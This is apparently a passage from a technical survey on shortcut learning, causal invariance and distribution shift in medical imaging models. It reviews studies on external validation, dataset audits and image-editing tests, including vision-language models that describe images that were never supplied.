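Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, used invariance to prove a result about prediction. Take a predictor f that looks only at an invariant set and outputs the average value of Y for the values it receives. No other predictor has a smaller worst-case error, which is

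max over Q of E_Q[(Y − f(X))²],

where Q runs over all environments in which the invariance holds and E_Q is the average in environment Q.

A small example shows what this means. Let X₁ be a cause of Y and X₂ an effect of it:

Y = X₁ + e

X₂ = Y + h

The variables X₁, e and h are independent and average zero. X₁ and e have a variance of 1. In the training data h has a variance of only 0.1, so X₂ is almost a copy of Y. If a model has X₁ alone, its best prediction is X₁ itself, and its average squared error is the variance of e, which is 1. With both inputs, the best prediction is

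0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂,

which misses Y by 0.09e − 0.91h. The average squared error is then 0.09² × 1 + 0.91² × 0.1, or about 0.09. Training on both inputs therefore produces a model that relies mostly on the effect.

Now suppose the instrument that measures X₂ is noisier at a new site, where the variance of h is 10. The same model has an error of 0.09² × 1 + 0.91² × 10, or about 8.3. The model that uses X₁ alone still has an error of 1, because neither X₁ nor e has changed.

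| Variance of h | Both inputs, weights from training | X₁ alone | Both inputs, refitted at the new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 8.27 | 1 | 0.91 |

The example also shows why the theorem is true. In one possible environment, X₂ is noise unrelated to Y. Every predictor has an error of at least 1 there, because the inputs contain no information about e. The model that uses X₁ alone has an error of 1 in every environment the theorem covers, so no other model can have a lower worst-case error.

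The model with this guarantee, which uses X₁ alone, has eleven times the error of the other model under the training conditions. The variance of h has to grow twelvefold before X₁ alone becomes the better choice. If the only possible change is the jump to a variance of 10, X₁ alone has the lower expected error only when the chance of that jump is more than one in nine. A hospital that cares most about rare disasters might still prefer X₁ alone.

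Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compare average errors in a model of the same form, where the strength of the link between Y and its effect varies across environments. Ignoring the effect lowers the average error when the link varies around zero, but when it varies around some other value, this improvement is guaranteed only if the variation is large enough. An unstable cue can therefore be worth using if its link with the target is mostly reliable.

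The last column of the table gives another reason to keep X₂. Even at a variance of 10, a developer who refits the weights at the new site does slightly better with both inputs than with X₁ alone. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation for linear models, assuming the developer has several sets of inputs that might be invariant and a few labelled examples from the new site. The number of examples needed to pick the best set grows as the difference in error between the sets shrinks, and with too few examples no method can reliably benefit from the causal knowledge. Large shifts produce large differences, so causal knowledge helps most when the new site is very unlike the old one.

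### Whether the mechanisms stay the same

The theorem assumes that Y depends on its causes in the same way at the new site, so it cannot be evidence for that assumption. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that developers cannot test the assumption on their training data. They also believe that no useful guarantee about an unseen environment is possible without a similar assumption. Support for the assumption has to come from knowledge of the mechanism, such as the physiology of pneumonia.

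Driving fits the theorem better than diagnosis does, because a driver's action is an effect of the scene, but a planner trained by imitation can still easily violate the theorem's assumptions. If drivers in one city stop for people waiting at a crossing and drivers in another do not, moving the planner between them amounts to an intervention on Y. A direct cause can also be missing from the inputs, as when the simulator's expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden from the cameras.

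Images raise a further difficulty because a single pixel is not a meaningful cause of anything. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, address this by assuming that hidden factors lie behind each image. *Core factors*, such as an animal's shape, determine the label. Core factors and *non-core factors*, such as the background, together determine the image. These mechanisms are the same in every environment, but the correlation between core and non-core factors can change. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network that ignores the non-core factors and has the lowest possible training loss is also optimal in any new environment whose core factors all occurred in the training data.

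Because of the condition about core factors, a pedestrian detector that relies only on people's appearance is not guaranteed to detect someone in a wheelchair if its training images contained no wheelchairs. Relying on relevant features therefore doesn't remove the need for varied data. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers with only a few training environments cannot verify the conditions that would guarantee success in a new one.

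### What carries over to diagnosis

Kostin and colleagues use skin cancer to show why the advice to use only causes is too strict. Taken literally, it would have a model predict the disease from its risk factors and ignore the mole. Their simplified causal graph has two groups of causes and two of symptoms, and one group of symptoms changes between populations with different skin tones. The causes form an invariant set. If the other group of symptoms doesn't change, adding it gives a larger invariant set that may predict much better. The theorem applies to any invariant set, so a model can use an effect of the disease and still have the guarantee.

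A model that receives only an image has a harder problem, because the image shows signs of the disease but few of its causes. As at the two invented hospitals, the same sign is weaker evidence where the disease is rarer. Suppose a model relies only on a true sign of disease and has 90% sensitivity and specificity wherever it is used. Its *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have the disease.

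| Patients with the disease, per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |

A doctor who learned to trust the alarms in the first setting would be wrong about two-thirds of them in the second, even though the model relies on the right feature and detects it equally well in both. Castro and colleagues call this change *prevalence shift*. A hospital can correct for it if it knows what share of its patients have the disease. An alarm from this model multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If 5% of patients have the disease, an alarm raises the odds from 1:19 to 9:19, a probability of 32%.

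The same correction would not have helped the model that read only the hospital's marker, because its sensitivity collapsed when the inpatient wards moved, even though the overall rate of pneumonia had not changed. In diagnosis, then, a true sign helps because P(sign | disease), rather than the quantity in the theorem, can stay the same, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same with it.

They stay the same only if the disease looks the same and the machine records it in the same way. Castro and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. *Acquisition shift* is a change in the scanner or its settings, which developers try to reduce by standardising the images. *Manifestation shift* is a change in how the disease shows in the body, and Castro and colleagues think it is impossible to correct without strong assumptions about what changed. For example, pneumonia might cast a fainter shadow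 in patients with weak immune systems. A model could miss many of these patients even though it relies on the feature a radiologist would want it to use.

### Causal predictors in sixteen real tasks

A worst-case guarantee does not show how often real changes are severe enough for causal features to perform better. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, using tabular data with columns such as age and education. Each task's data divided naturally into domains, such as racial groups for predicting diabetes.

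For each task, Nastl and Hardt used published research to select the features that almost certainly affect the target and are hard to explain as effects of it. For diabetes, these included education and past smoking. They also made a longer list of "arguably causal" features, such as obesity, which can contribute to diabetes but can also result from its treatment. They then trained about 42,000 models on different feature sets and tested them in domains not used for training.

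In all 16 tasks, the models using every available feature were the most accurate in both the old and the new domains, within the margin of error. In 7 tasks, their accuracy also dropped significantly less between domains. Accuracy dropped less with the causal features in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where the models predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Five tasks included features that were clearly effects of the target, and adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. Methods designed to learn invariant relationships, such as invariant risk minimisation, did no better than ordinary training on the arguably causal features.

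Part of the explanation is that the causal sets were often very small. The hospital mortality data had 7,491 features, of which only 5 counted as causal. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models with causal features did little more than predict the majority outcome, which made them stable but not useful.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the tasks did not meet the theorem's conditions. They examined three of the datasets in which causal features had done worst. Many features labelled causal were among those whose relationship with the target changed most between domains, while for many of the other features that relationship hardly changed. They suggest that Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features or that unmeasured common causes interfered. In their own simulation, a model with all features outperformed one with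 only causal features when the non-causal features kept their link with the target, but did worse when that link reversed.

This reply supports the theorem better than the practical advice. Nastl and Hardt accept the theorem and dispute only how often its assumptions hold. They repeated their tests after adding or removing single features and with 500 random subsets per task, and almost nothing beat the full set. A few labelling mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain the result. Unmeasured causes might explain it, but a developer would face the same problem. Nastl and Hardt also point out that social scientists rarely expect causal relationships to hold everywhere. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less in California.

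The implications for images are less clear. People chose the columns in these tables because they seemed worth recording, so the tables may contain few cues as fragile as a hospital's marker, whereas an X-ray contains every trace the machine left on it. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that when an extreme shortcut was planted in clinical data, ordinary training produced models that relied on it completely and did worse than chance when it was reversed. Nastl and Hardt themselves mention promising results for causal methods on two image datasets, one of them photographs of wild animals. Both findings fit the small example above, where the causal input does better only after a large change.

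### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

If real changes rarely make shortcuts harmful, developers could ignore causation and just improve ordinary accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) provide the best evidence for this view in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and measured each model's accuracy on held-back images from the training source and on images from a different source. When they plotted one accuracy against the other on a suitable scale, the models usually fell close to a straight line. R², which is 1 for a perfect line, was 0.996 for a newly collected version of the ImageNet photograph collection and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Accuracy was often lower on the new images, but the models that did best on images from the training source also did best on the new ones.

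The pattern did not hold on Camelyon17, a dataset in which models look for tumours in images of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals. Models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accurate at a new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation. Miller and colleagues attribute the shift between hospitals largely to differences in how they stain and photograph the tissue. A buyer comparing these models by their ordinary test scores would have learned almost nothing about their accuracy at a new hospital.

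Later work found more exceptions. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets where the models that did better on familiar examples did worse on unfamiliar ones. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relationship. Wrong labels and irrelevant features are both common in medicine, where many labels come from radiology reports and images carry traces of the scanner.

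*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further and attributes the straight lines to the choice of test data. It argues that many popular benchmarks contain no change that would make a shortcut harmful, so they cannot measure whether a model is protected against shortcuts. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Olawale Salaudeen, who worked on the misspecification paper, criticises the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in use. Averaging results across a benchmark can also hide the harm shortcuts do. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found coherent groups of images within widely used benchmarks for which the usual relationship did not hold.

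These criticisms explain why a straight line is weak evidence that shortcuts are harmless, but they do not show how often harmful changes occur. A benchmark built only from reversed shortcuts would favour causal features by design, and a benchmark with no reversed shortcuts favours ordinary training. A search through thousands of images for a group that breaks the pattern is also likely to find one, although the groups found are coherent, which suggests that they are not due to chance alone.

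For a photo-sorting app, average performance over likely changes may matter most, and in that case the evidence mostly favours using every feature that predicts well. But the developer of a tumour detector that might drop to chance at the next hospital has good reason to give up some accuracy for features with a known mechanism, provided that the loss is small and a large change is plausible. The theorem and the experiments support this conclusion, but not the stronger claim that every reliable model must rely on causal features.

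### Stable cues that are not causal

Peters and colleagues show that developers need more than data from many places to find the causally relevant features, even if they keep only what predicts equally well in all of them. If the environments are identical, comparing them cannot rule out any cue. More varied environments rule out more, but several different sets of inputs can still be invariant. Their method therefore reports only the inputs that belong to every invariant set, which may be very few or none.

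A cue can also be stable for reasons unrelated to the target's mechanism. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (Cheng and Li, 2026) mentions shared imaging methods, recurring backgrounds and traces of preprocessing. If every hospital in a study compresses its X-rays with the same software, for example, traces of the compression will be equally present in every hospital's images.

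Cheng and Li propose to test whether a feature is causally effective by changing part of the network's internal representation. They replace one part with values from other images and check whether the network still answers correctly, then repeat the check with that part kept and the rest replaced. The test can identify stable features that contribute nothing to the prediction. But it measures only whether the network relies on a feature, so an irrelevant feature can pass. A chest drain would probably pass, because a network that uses drains to detect collapsed lungs would make more mistakes at every hospital without that information.

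The drain is also a difficult case for the original argument, because it may be a more stable cue than the appearance of the lung. A model that relies on drains can perform consistently as long as the mix of treated and untreated patients stays the same. Bell and Wang give a similar example, predicting tides from moonlight, in which the cue does no harm. So, strictly speaking, a model can be reliable without relying on causally relevant features.

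Knowing the mechanism also lets a developer predict where the stability will end. Someone who knows why patients have drains can expect the model to fail on undiagnosed patients, even if it has scored equally well at every hospital in the study.

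## Tests that use other data

Knowing why patients have chest drains helps only if someone has found out that the model uses the drains. The simplest tests for this change which images the model classifies, without altering the model or any image.

### Testing at another hospital

*External validation* means testing a model on data from places that supplied none of its training data. It directly measures how well the model works somewhere new, whatever the reason for its success or failure. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) screened 318 abstracts of studies published since 2022 and rejected 211 because they had no external validation. In the six studies that met all their criteria, the median drop in AUC was about 0.03. They also cite an earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms, in which 81% did worse on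 outside data and nearly a quarter had an AUC drop of at least 0.10.

A model that relies on hospital markers would show such a drop, but so might a model that has learned no shortcut. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* reports that an X-ray network had an AUC of 0.85 on its own collection and 0.73 on another, and concludes that the network had learned several shortcuts. In another study, reviewed by Suleman and colleagues, a network for detecting neck fractures was tested on older trauma patients. Its sensitivity hardly changed, from 85% to 86%, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. Suleman and colleagues suggest that age-related changes in anatomy or differences in scan quality may be responsible.

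The labels can also change between hospitals. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, studied networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans, using 53 patients from four centres and outlines by seven annotators. They reweighted the original cases to imitate a change in only the scanner or only the annotator. If Δ is the drop that a change causes, the scanner's share of the total is

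½ × Δ(scanner) + ½ × [Δ(both) − Δ(annotator)],

which averages the effect of changing the scanner first and changing it second.

With a new annotator, annotation contributed 7.4% to the change in an overlap score and the scanner contributed 1.6%. With a new centre, the scanner contributed 6.5% and annotation 2.6%. The two larger figures are only rough, because the reported spread around each is greater than the figure itself. When the annotator accounts for the drop, the reference labels have changed, and the model may be outlining lesions as well as before. Prevalence shift can also cause a drop, and *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that correcting for scanner differences will not fix that kind of drop.

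A drop therefore gives a developer a reason to look for a shortcut, but does not identify one. The absence of a drop is even less informative if the outside data contain the same shortcut. Suppose the two invented hospitals belong to a chain that uses one marker at its inpatient sites and another at its outpatient sites. At two more hospitals in the chain with the same mix of patients, the model that reads only the marker would again have an AUC of 0.75.

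Something similar can happen with real data. DeGrave and colleagues found that, in both of their COVID-19 datasets, networks could recognise whether the X-ray beam had entered the patient from the front or the back. Staff often take front-to-back films of patients who are too ill to stand, so this cue could predict disease at many hospitals. An external test is more informative if the developer chooses a hospital where the suspected cue is not linked to the disease in the usual way.

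### Comparing cases with and without the cue

A developer who suspects a particular cue can also divide one test set by it and score each group separately. It helps to divide the images by disease as well. These invented figures show how often a model flags a collapsed lung in each of the four groups:

| | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 90% | 60% |
| No collapsed lung | 40% | 5% |

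As in the real chest-drain study, the top row alone could also mean that untreated collapses are harder to see. The bottom row makes reliance on the drain more likely. Some patients have a drain but no visible collapse, for example because the lung has expanded again, and the model raises eight times as many false alarms on them as on patients without a drain. Untreated collapses being harder to see cannot explain these false alarms, but the evidence is still not conclusive, because patients with drains are sicker in other ways that may show in the lung.

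The groups that matter most are often the smallest. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that medical datasets are often small and contain few cases without the shortcut. If only 40 of the collapsed lungs in the invented test had no drain, the margin of error on the 60% sensitivity would be about 15 percentage points.

Developers cannot make this comparison if nobody has recorded the cue. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes tracking every possible cue as impractical, partly because hospitals collect and label their records inconsistently. Someone can add the missing labels by hand, as the radiologist did for chest drains, but only for a cue that people can see and have thought of.

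Recorded labels may also be too coarse. In one experiment with *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts, the researchers combined Black, Asian, Hispanic and other patients into a "non-White" group because the samples were small. They acknowledge that this may hide patterns specific to one of those groups.

### Models with equal scores

A developer who trains the same network twice on the same images may get two models that rely on different cues. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-back data. For instance, if a lung shadow and a scanner trace predict the label equally well, the random numbers used to start training may determine which one a network uses.

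To test for this, they trained several copies of a network that differed only in those random numbers, then compared the copies on *stress tests*, which measure behaviour that ordinary test scores miss. If the training data force every model to use the same shortcut, all the copies should fail in the same way. If the copies have similar ordinary scores but very different stress-test scores, the training data do not determine which cues a model will use.

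One experiment used a network that detects diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. The researchers made ten copies and tested them on 3,712 images from familiar cameras and 287 from a camera type absent from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera. A smaller test set produces more variation by itself, but a statistical test that allowed for this still found a difference (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities on all four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed on the new camera.

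The evidence from a second medical model was weaker. Ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels to estimate how much variation to expect from small groups alone. Chance was unlikely to explain the variation for one skin type (p = 0.03, 798 images), but it could explain the variation for the other three they tested. One such result in four tests is not strong evidence, and they describe it as exploratory.

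Larger models trained on more data still have the problem, though to a lesser degree. Pairs of copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, disagreed on 25% of photographs from a familiar collection and 51% of those from a collection that other researchers had gathered differently. Pairs of copies of a larger network trained on much more data disagreed on 9% and 25%. The disagreement probably rises partly because the second collection's images are harder, and models that make more mistakes have more ways to disagree.

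These comparisons don't identify the cue behind a difference, and copies that agree may all have learned the same shortcut. But the results mean that a successful external validation applies only to the weights that were tested. A company that retrains its model needs to repeat the test, even if the training images and the ordinary test score are the same.

### Auditing a dataset before training

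Developers can look for possible shortcuts before they have a model to test. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method for doing this from researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It gives each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, two scores. *Utility* measures how much the attribute reveals about the label, and *detectability* measures how well a network can work out the attribute from the image. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores high on both. For example, a hospital's name might predict the disease well, but a model that receives only the image cannot use it unless the image contains some trace of the hospital.

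Utility is based on mutual information,

H(label) − H(label | attribute),

where H is the uncertainty about the label, before and after someone learns the attribute. This is the same as the lowest average cross-entropy that a model could reach without the attribute, minus the lowest it could reach with the attribute alone. For the two invented hospitals, it is 0.533 − 0.436 = 0.097, which is exactly the reduction in loss that a network gained by reading the marker. G-AUDIT also adjusts the figure for chance and rescales it, so that an attribute identical to the label scores 1.

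To measure detectability, the researchers train a network to predict the attribute from the image, then calculate the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. They rotate the data so that each image's prediction comes from a network that did not train on it. A network might predict that a film came from hospital A because the film shows pneumonia. To prevent this in anticausal tasks, the researchers train a separate network for each label, so that all of a network's images have the same diagnosis.

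They skip that step in causal tasks, because looking only at cases with the same label can create a correlation. Among patients who died, for example, those without wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated in the population.

The researchers applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images, where the task was to separate malignant from benign conditions. They left out images with missing attributes.

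| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The original height and width were highly detectable even though the researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that these attributes stand in for the type of camera or the clinic. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) gives an example of how that could mislead a model, in which a clinic for high-risk patients and a general dermatology practice used different cameras and one of them regularly placed rulers beside the lesions. Skin colour had no measurable utility for predicting malignancy in this dataset, but a model might still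 work better on some skin colours than others.

The researchers also estimated how much damage a utility as small as 0.05 could do. They added an artificial mark to the images, varied how closely it matched the label, and trained a model on each version. They tested the models on images where the mark always indicated the wrong label. The AUC fell by about 0.2 at the utilities they had found in the skin dataset. This is roughly a worst case, because a real camera would seldom be as easy to detect as the mark, and its link with disease would seldom reverse completely.

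The researchers also audited 5,201 passages from medical records, for three tasks in which a model judges whether a doctor's wording stigmatises the patient. In the tasks on compliance with treatment and on descriptions of appearance or demeanour, the doctor's specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. In the task on credibility and obstinacy, all three attributes had low utility, although sex was more detectable than any attribute was in the other two tasks. A model that recognises the specialty could still treat groups of patients differently, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

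The scores describe a risk in the data, but a model trained on those data may not rely on the attribute. There is some evidence that the risk is real. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which presented an earlier version of the method, used results from hundreds of trained models to show that the method reliably identified nearly imperceptible artefacts that biased those models. The audit is also useful for test data, because an attribute with high scores in the test data could hide a model's reliance on it.

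G-AUDIT cannot determine whether an attribute is causally relevant. If someone had recorded the lung shadow as an attribute, it would score highly on both measures. Drenkow and colleagues say that experts still have to separate useful features from flaws in the data. The method can find cases like the chest drain only if the dataset records which patients have one, although Drenkow and colleagues say it would find them automatically.

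### Changing how much a model encodes

Brown and colleagues' method, *shortcut testing*, also retrains the model. It requires a recorded attribute, such as age, and a network with two outputs, one for the disease and one for the attribute, that share the same internal layers. During training, errors in the age prediction produce corrections to those layers, and the researchers multiply these corrections by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the layers encode more information about age, and a negative one removes it. The 125 versions described earlier came from 25 factors with five random starts each.

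They measured how much age information each version retained and how unequally it performed across patient ages. To measure this inequality, they fitted one curve to sensitivity by age and another to the false-alarm rate by age, then averaged the sizes of the two slopes. If the average is s, performance changes by a factor of about e^(10s) over ten years, so an s of 0.02 means a difference of 22% per decade. The ordinary chest X-ray models, which had no second output, showed differences of 11% to 22%.

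Across versions, the two measures were weakly correlated on the original X-ray data and strongly correlated on the skewed data, as reported earlier. On the skewed data, removing age information roughly halved the disparity and slightly reduced accuracy, so it helped less than balancing the ages did. In the test of race and enlarged hearts, the rank correlation between racial information and unfairness was 0.47.

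The method found no shortcut for acne, but this result is inconclusive. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model's performance differed by up to 53% per decade. Brown and colleagues suggest causes for this difference other than a shortcut, such as a condition looking different in different groups or labels of uneven quality. But the correlation was 0.18 in magnitude (p = 0.07), not far from the 0.22 (p = 0.02) that they counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data, so a small shortcut could still be present.

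A null result is also uninformative if the factors barely change what the model encodes, or if some age groups are too small to measure fairness reliably. Because the test measures differences between groups of patients, it can miss a shortcut that affects all of them equally. For example, a model might rely on a scanner trace that works at one hospital but fails at another for every age group. To find that shortcut, a developer could vary how strongly the model encodes the scanner and measure its accuracy at the second hospital.

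## Tests that change the image

Comparing groups of patients can never rule out every other explanation for a difference in a model's output, because patients with chest drains, for example, differ from other patients in more than the drain. Testers can avoid this problem by editing an image and running the model on both versions. The patient, the disease and the scanner stay the same, so a change in the output comes from the edit. The melanoma test similarly compared photographs of the same moles with and without surgical ink.

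### Removing a feature and adding it

A feature is *necessary* for a model's output if the output falls when someone removes the feature, and *sufficient* if the output rises when someone adds it. If f is the model's score for a disease, the two effects are

necessity = f(image with the feature) − f(same image, feature removed)

sufficiency = f(same image, feature added) − f(image without the feature).

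Three invented pneumonia models show why testers need both measures. The edits involve the hospital's marker in the corner of the film.

| The model flags a film if it finds | Marker removed from a film with marker and shadow | Marker added to a film with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Marker or shadow | Still flagged | Now flagged |
| Marker and shadow together | No longer flagged | Still clear |
| Shadow | Still flagged | Still clear |

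Only removing markers would miss a model that accepts either a marker or signs of disease, and only adding them would miss a model that needs both. Both edits measure how much the model relies on a feature, so a radiologist still has to judge whether that feature is relevant.

### Removing the whole image

The crudest edit removes the entire image. This test suits vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words, because they can still try to answer from the question alone. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models (two versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks, three of them medical. It left out the images without telling the models, then divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The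 figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

Part of the accuracy that remains without images comes from lucky guesses. On a yes/no benchmark, a model that scored 75% with images and guessed at random without them would keep 67% of its accuracy. The table below gives figures for GPT-5.1. Its last column corrects for guessing, assuming five options per question on the two medical benchmarks and four on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions.

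| Benchmark | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (general medicine) | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |

Even after the correction, GPT-5.1 kept about half of its performance on questions that were supposed to test vision.

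Asadi and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading image-reading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Unlike the model, the radiologists presumably had not practiced on questions written in the same style. The model had learned a shortcut, predicting answers from the wording of the questions.

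These scores are strong evidence against the benchmarks but weaker evidence against the models, because a model that can answer from the wording may still use the image when it has one. GPT-5.1 scored 18 to 28 percentage points higher with the images than without them. Asadi and colleagues argue that a high benchmark score cannot show that a model used the images, not that models never use them.

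The models' answers when the image was missing are more direct evidence about the models themselves. When asked 200 questions about images that nobody had attached, the leading models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a *mirage*. When they repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a missing scan or photograph, its answers leaned towards disease, and common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack. If an upload failed in a clinic, a model like this might return a diagnosis instead of an error message.

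Ordinary training does little to prevent this. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, calculate how much a model loses by ignoring the image. With A for the answer, Q for the question and V for the image, the best possible model that ignores V has an average loss higher than the best model overall by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H is uncertainty, as in the dataset audit described earlier. If the question almost gives the answer away, this difference is close to zero, and training has little reason to prefer the model that looks. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline.

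### Why prompts that ask for a guess score lower

To find questions that don't need the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was less accurate with this instruction than when the image was removed without telling it, on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in 5 and the same in 2. They suggest that the model draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it responds as if an image were present, and reasons more cautiously from the question alone when told to guess.

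They describe this explanation as an inference. The two prompts also differed in that only the guessing prompt asked for a written reason. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes that some mirages come from habits of language and others from a false picture that the model forms internally, but leaves the causal test to future work. Whatever the cause, designers who rely on guessing prompts will miss some questions that models can answer without the image.

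Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend removing every question that at least one of the models under comparison answers correctly without the image and without being told it is missing. With three models, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions on each benchmark. Some of this is luck, since three models guessing independently among five options would remove 49%. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, the three models scored between 15% and 23% with the images, about what random guessing would give. These questions may be the hardest, but the images gave the models little help in answering them.

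### Blank and mismatched images

A model may behave differently when it receives no image than when it receives a useless one. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases on yes/no questions from three medical benchmarks, using seven fairly small open models.

| Input | Accuracy | Average confidence | "Yes" answers | Same answer as with the real image |
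|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 76.2% | 87.1% | 48.7% | |
| No image | 54.4% | 79.0% | 49.6% | 60.4% |
| Black image | 54.0% | 79.4% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Unrelated medical image | 56.0% | 90.1% | 29.4% | 61.9% |

About half of the answers would match by chance, so these models did depend on the image to a large extent. Their confidence is more worrying, because it barely dropped when the image was missing and was higher with an unrelated image than with the right one.

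The table also shows that a black image reduced the share of "yes" answers from about half to less than a third, even though it holds no more medical information than no image. The models were therefore responding to the blackness, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a black, random or blurred image may introduce a cue of its own.

*Counterfactual answer sensitivity* uses such edits to predict which of a model's answers are wrong. It takes the answer the model gave with the real image and measures how its log-probability changes under four altered inputs (no image, a black image, a noisy one and a blurred one). A simple statistical model then turns nine summary measures into a risk of error. The method detected errors with an AUC of 0.736, compared with 0.616 for the strongest baseline and 0.586 for the best version of a method that mainly checks whether repeated answers agree.

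Whether the answer stayed the same barely predicted errors by itself, with an AUC of 0.538. The shift in the balance between "yes" and "no" predicted them much better, with an AUC of 0.711. So a doctor who blanked out one image and saw the same answer would learn little about whether that answer was wrong. The method can also miss shortcuts, because it detects errors and a shortcut often gives the right answer.

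Some larger and newer models fail similar tests. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models each question with the right image, an unrelated image from the same field, an unrelated image from another field, and a black image. When the image was unrelated or black, Claude Opus 4.8 answered without expressing uncertainty 76% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 97% of the time. These figures may be too high, because the automated judge checked only for uncertainty and could have counted responses that confidently said the picture showed something else. When the prompt also asked the models to classify the image, the rates fell to 15% and 24%. Ahmed and colleagues used a judge with information about what each image showed and still found mirage rates of 45% to 88% in the models they tested before any extra training.

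The wording of the instructions matters a great deal. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, with instructions that explicitly allowed them to ask for a better image. On 183 plain grey images, none of the models reported the disease finding in the question, and all of them asked for a better image. But a model that detects a blank image may still ignore the lesion in a real one, and only a smaller edit can test for that.

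### Covering or swapping part of the evidence

Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's keeps the image realistic but changes everything in it. Covering a region with a box changes less, but ordinary X-rays don't contain such boxes, so a model's score may fall because the image is unusual.

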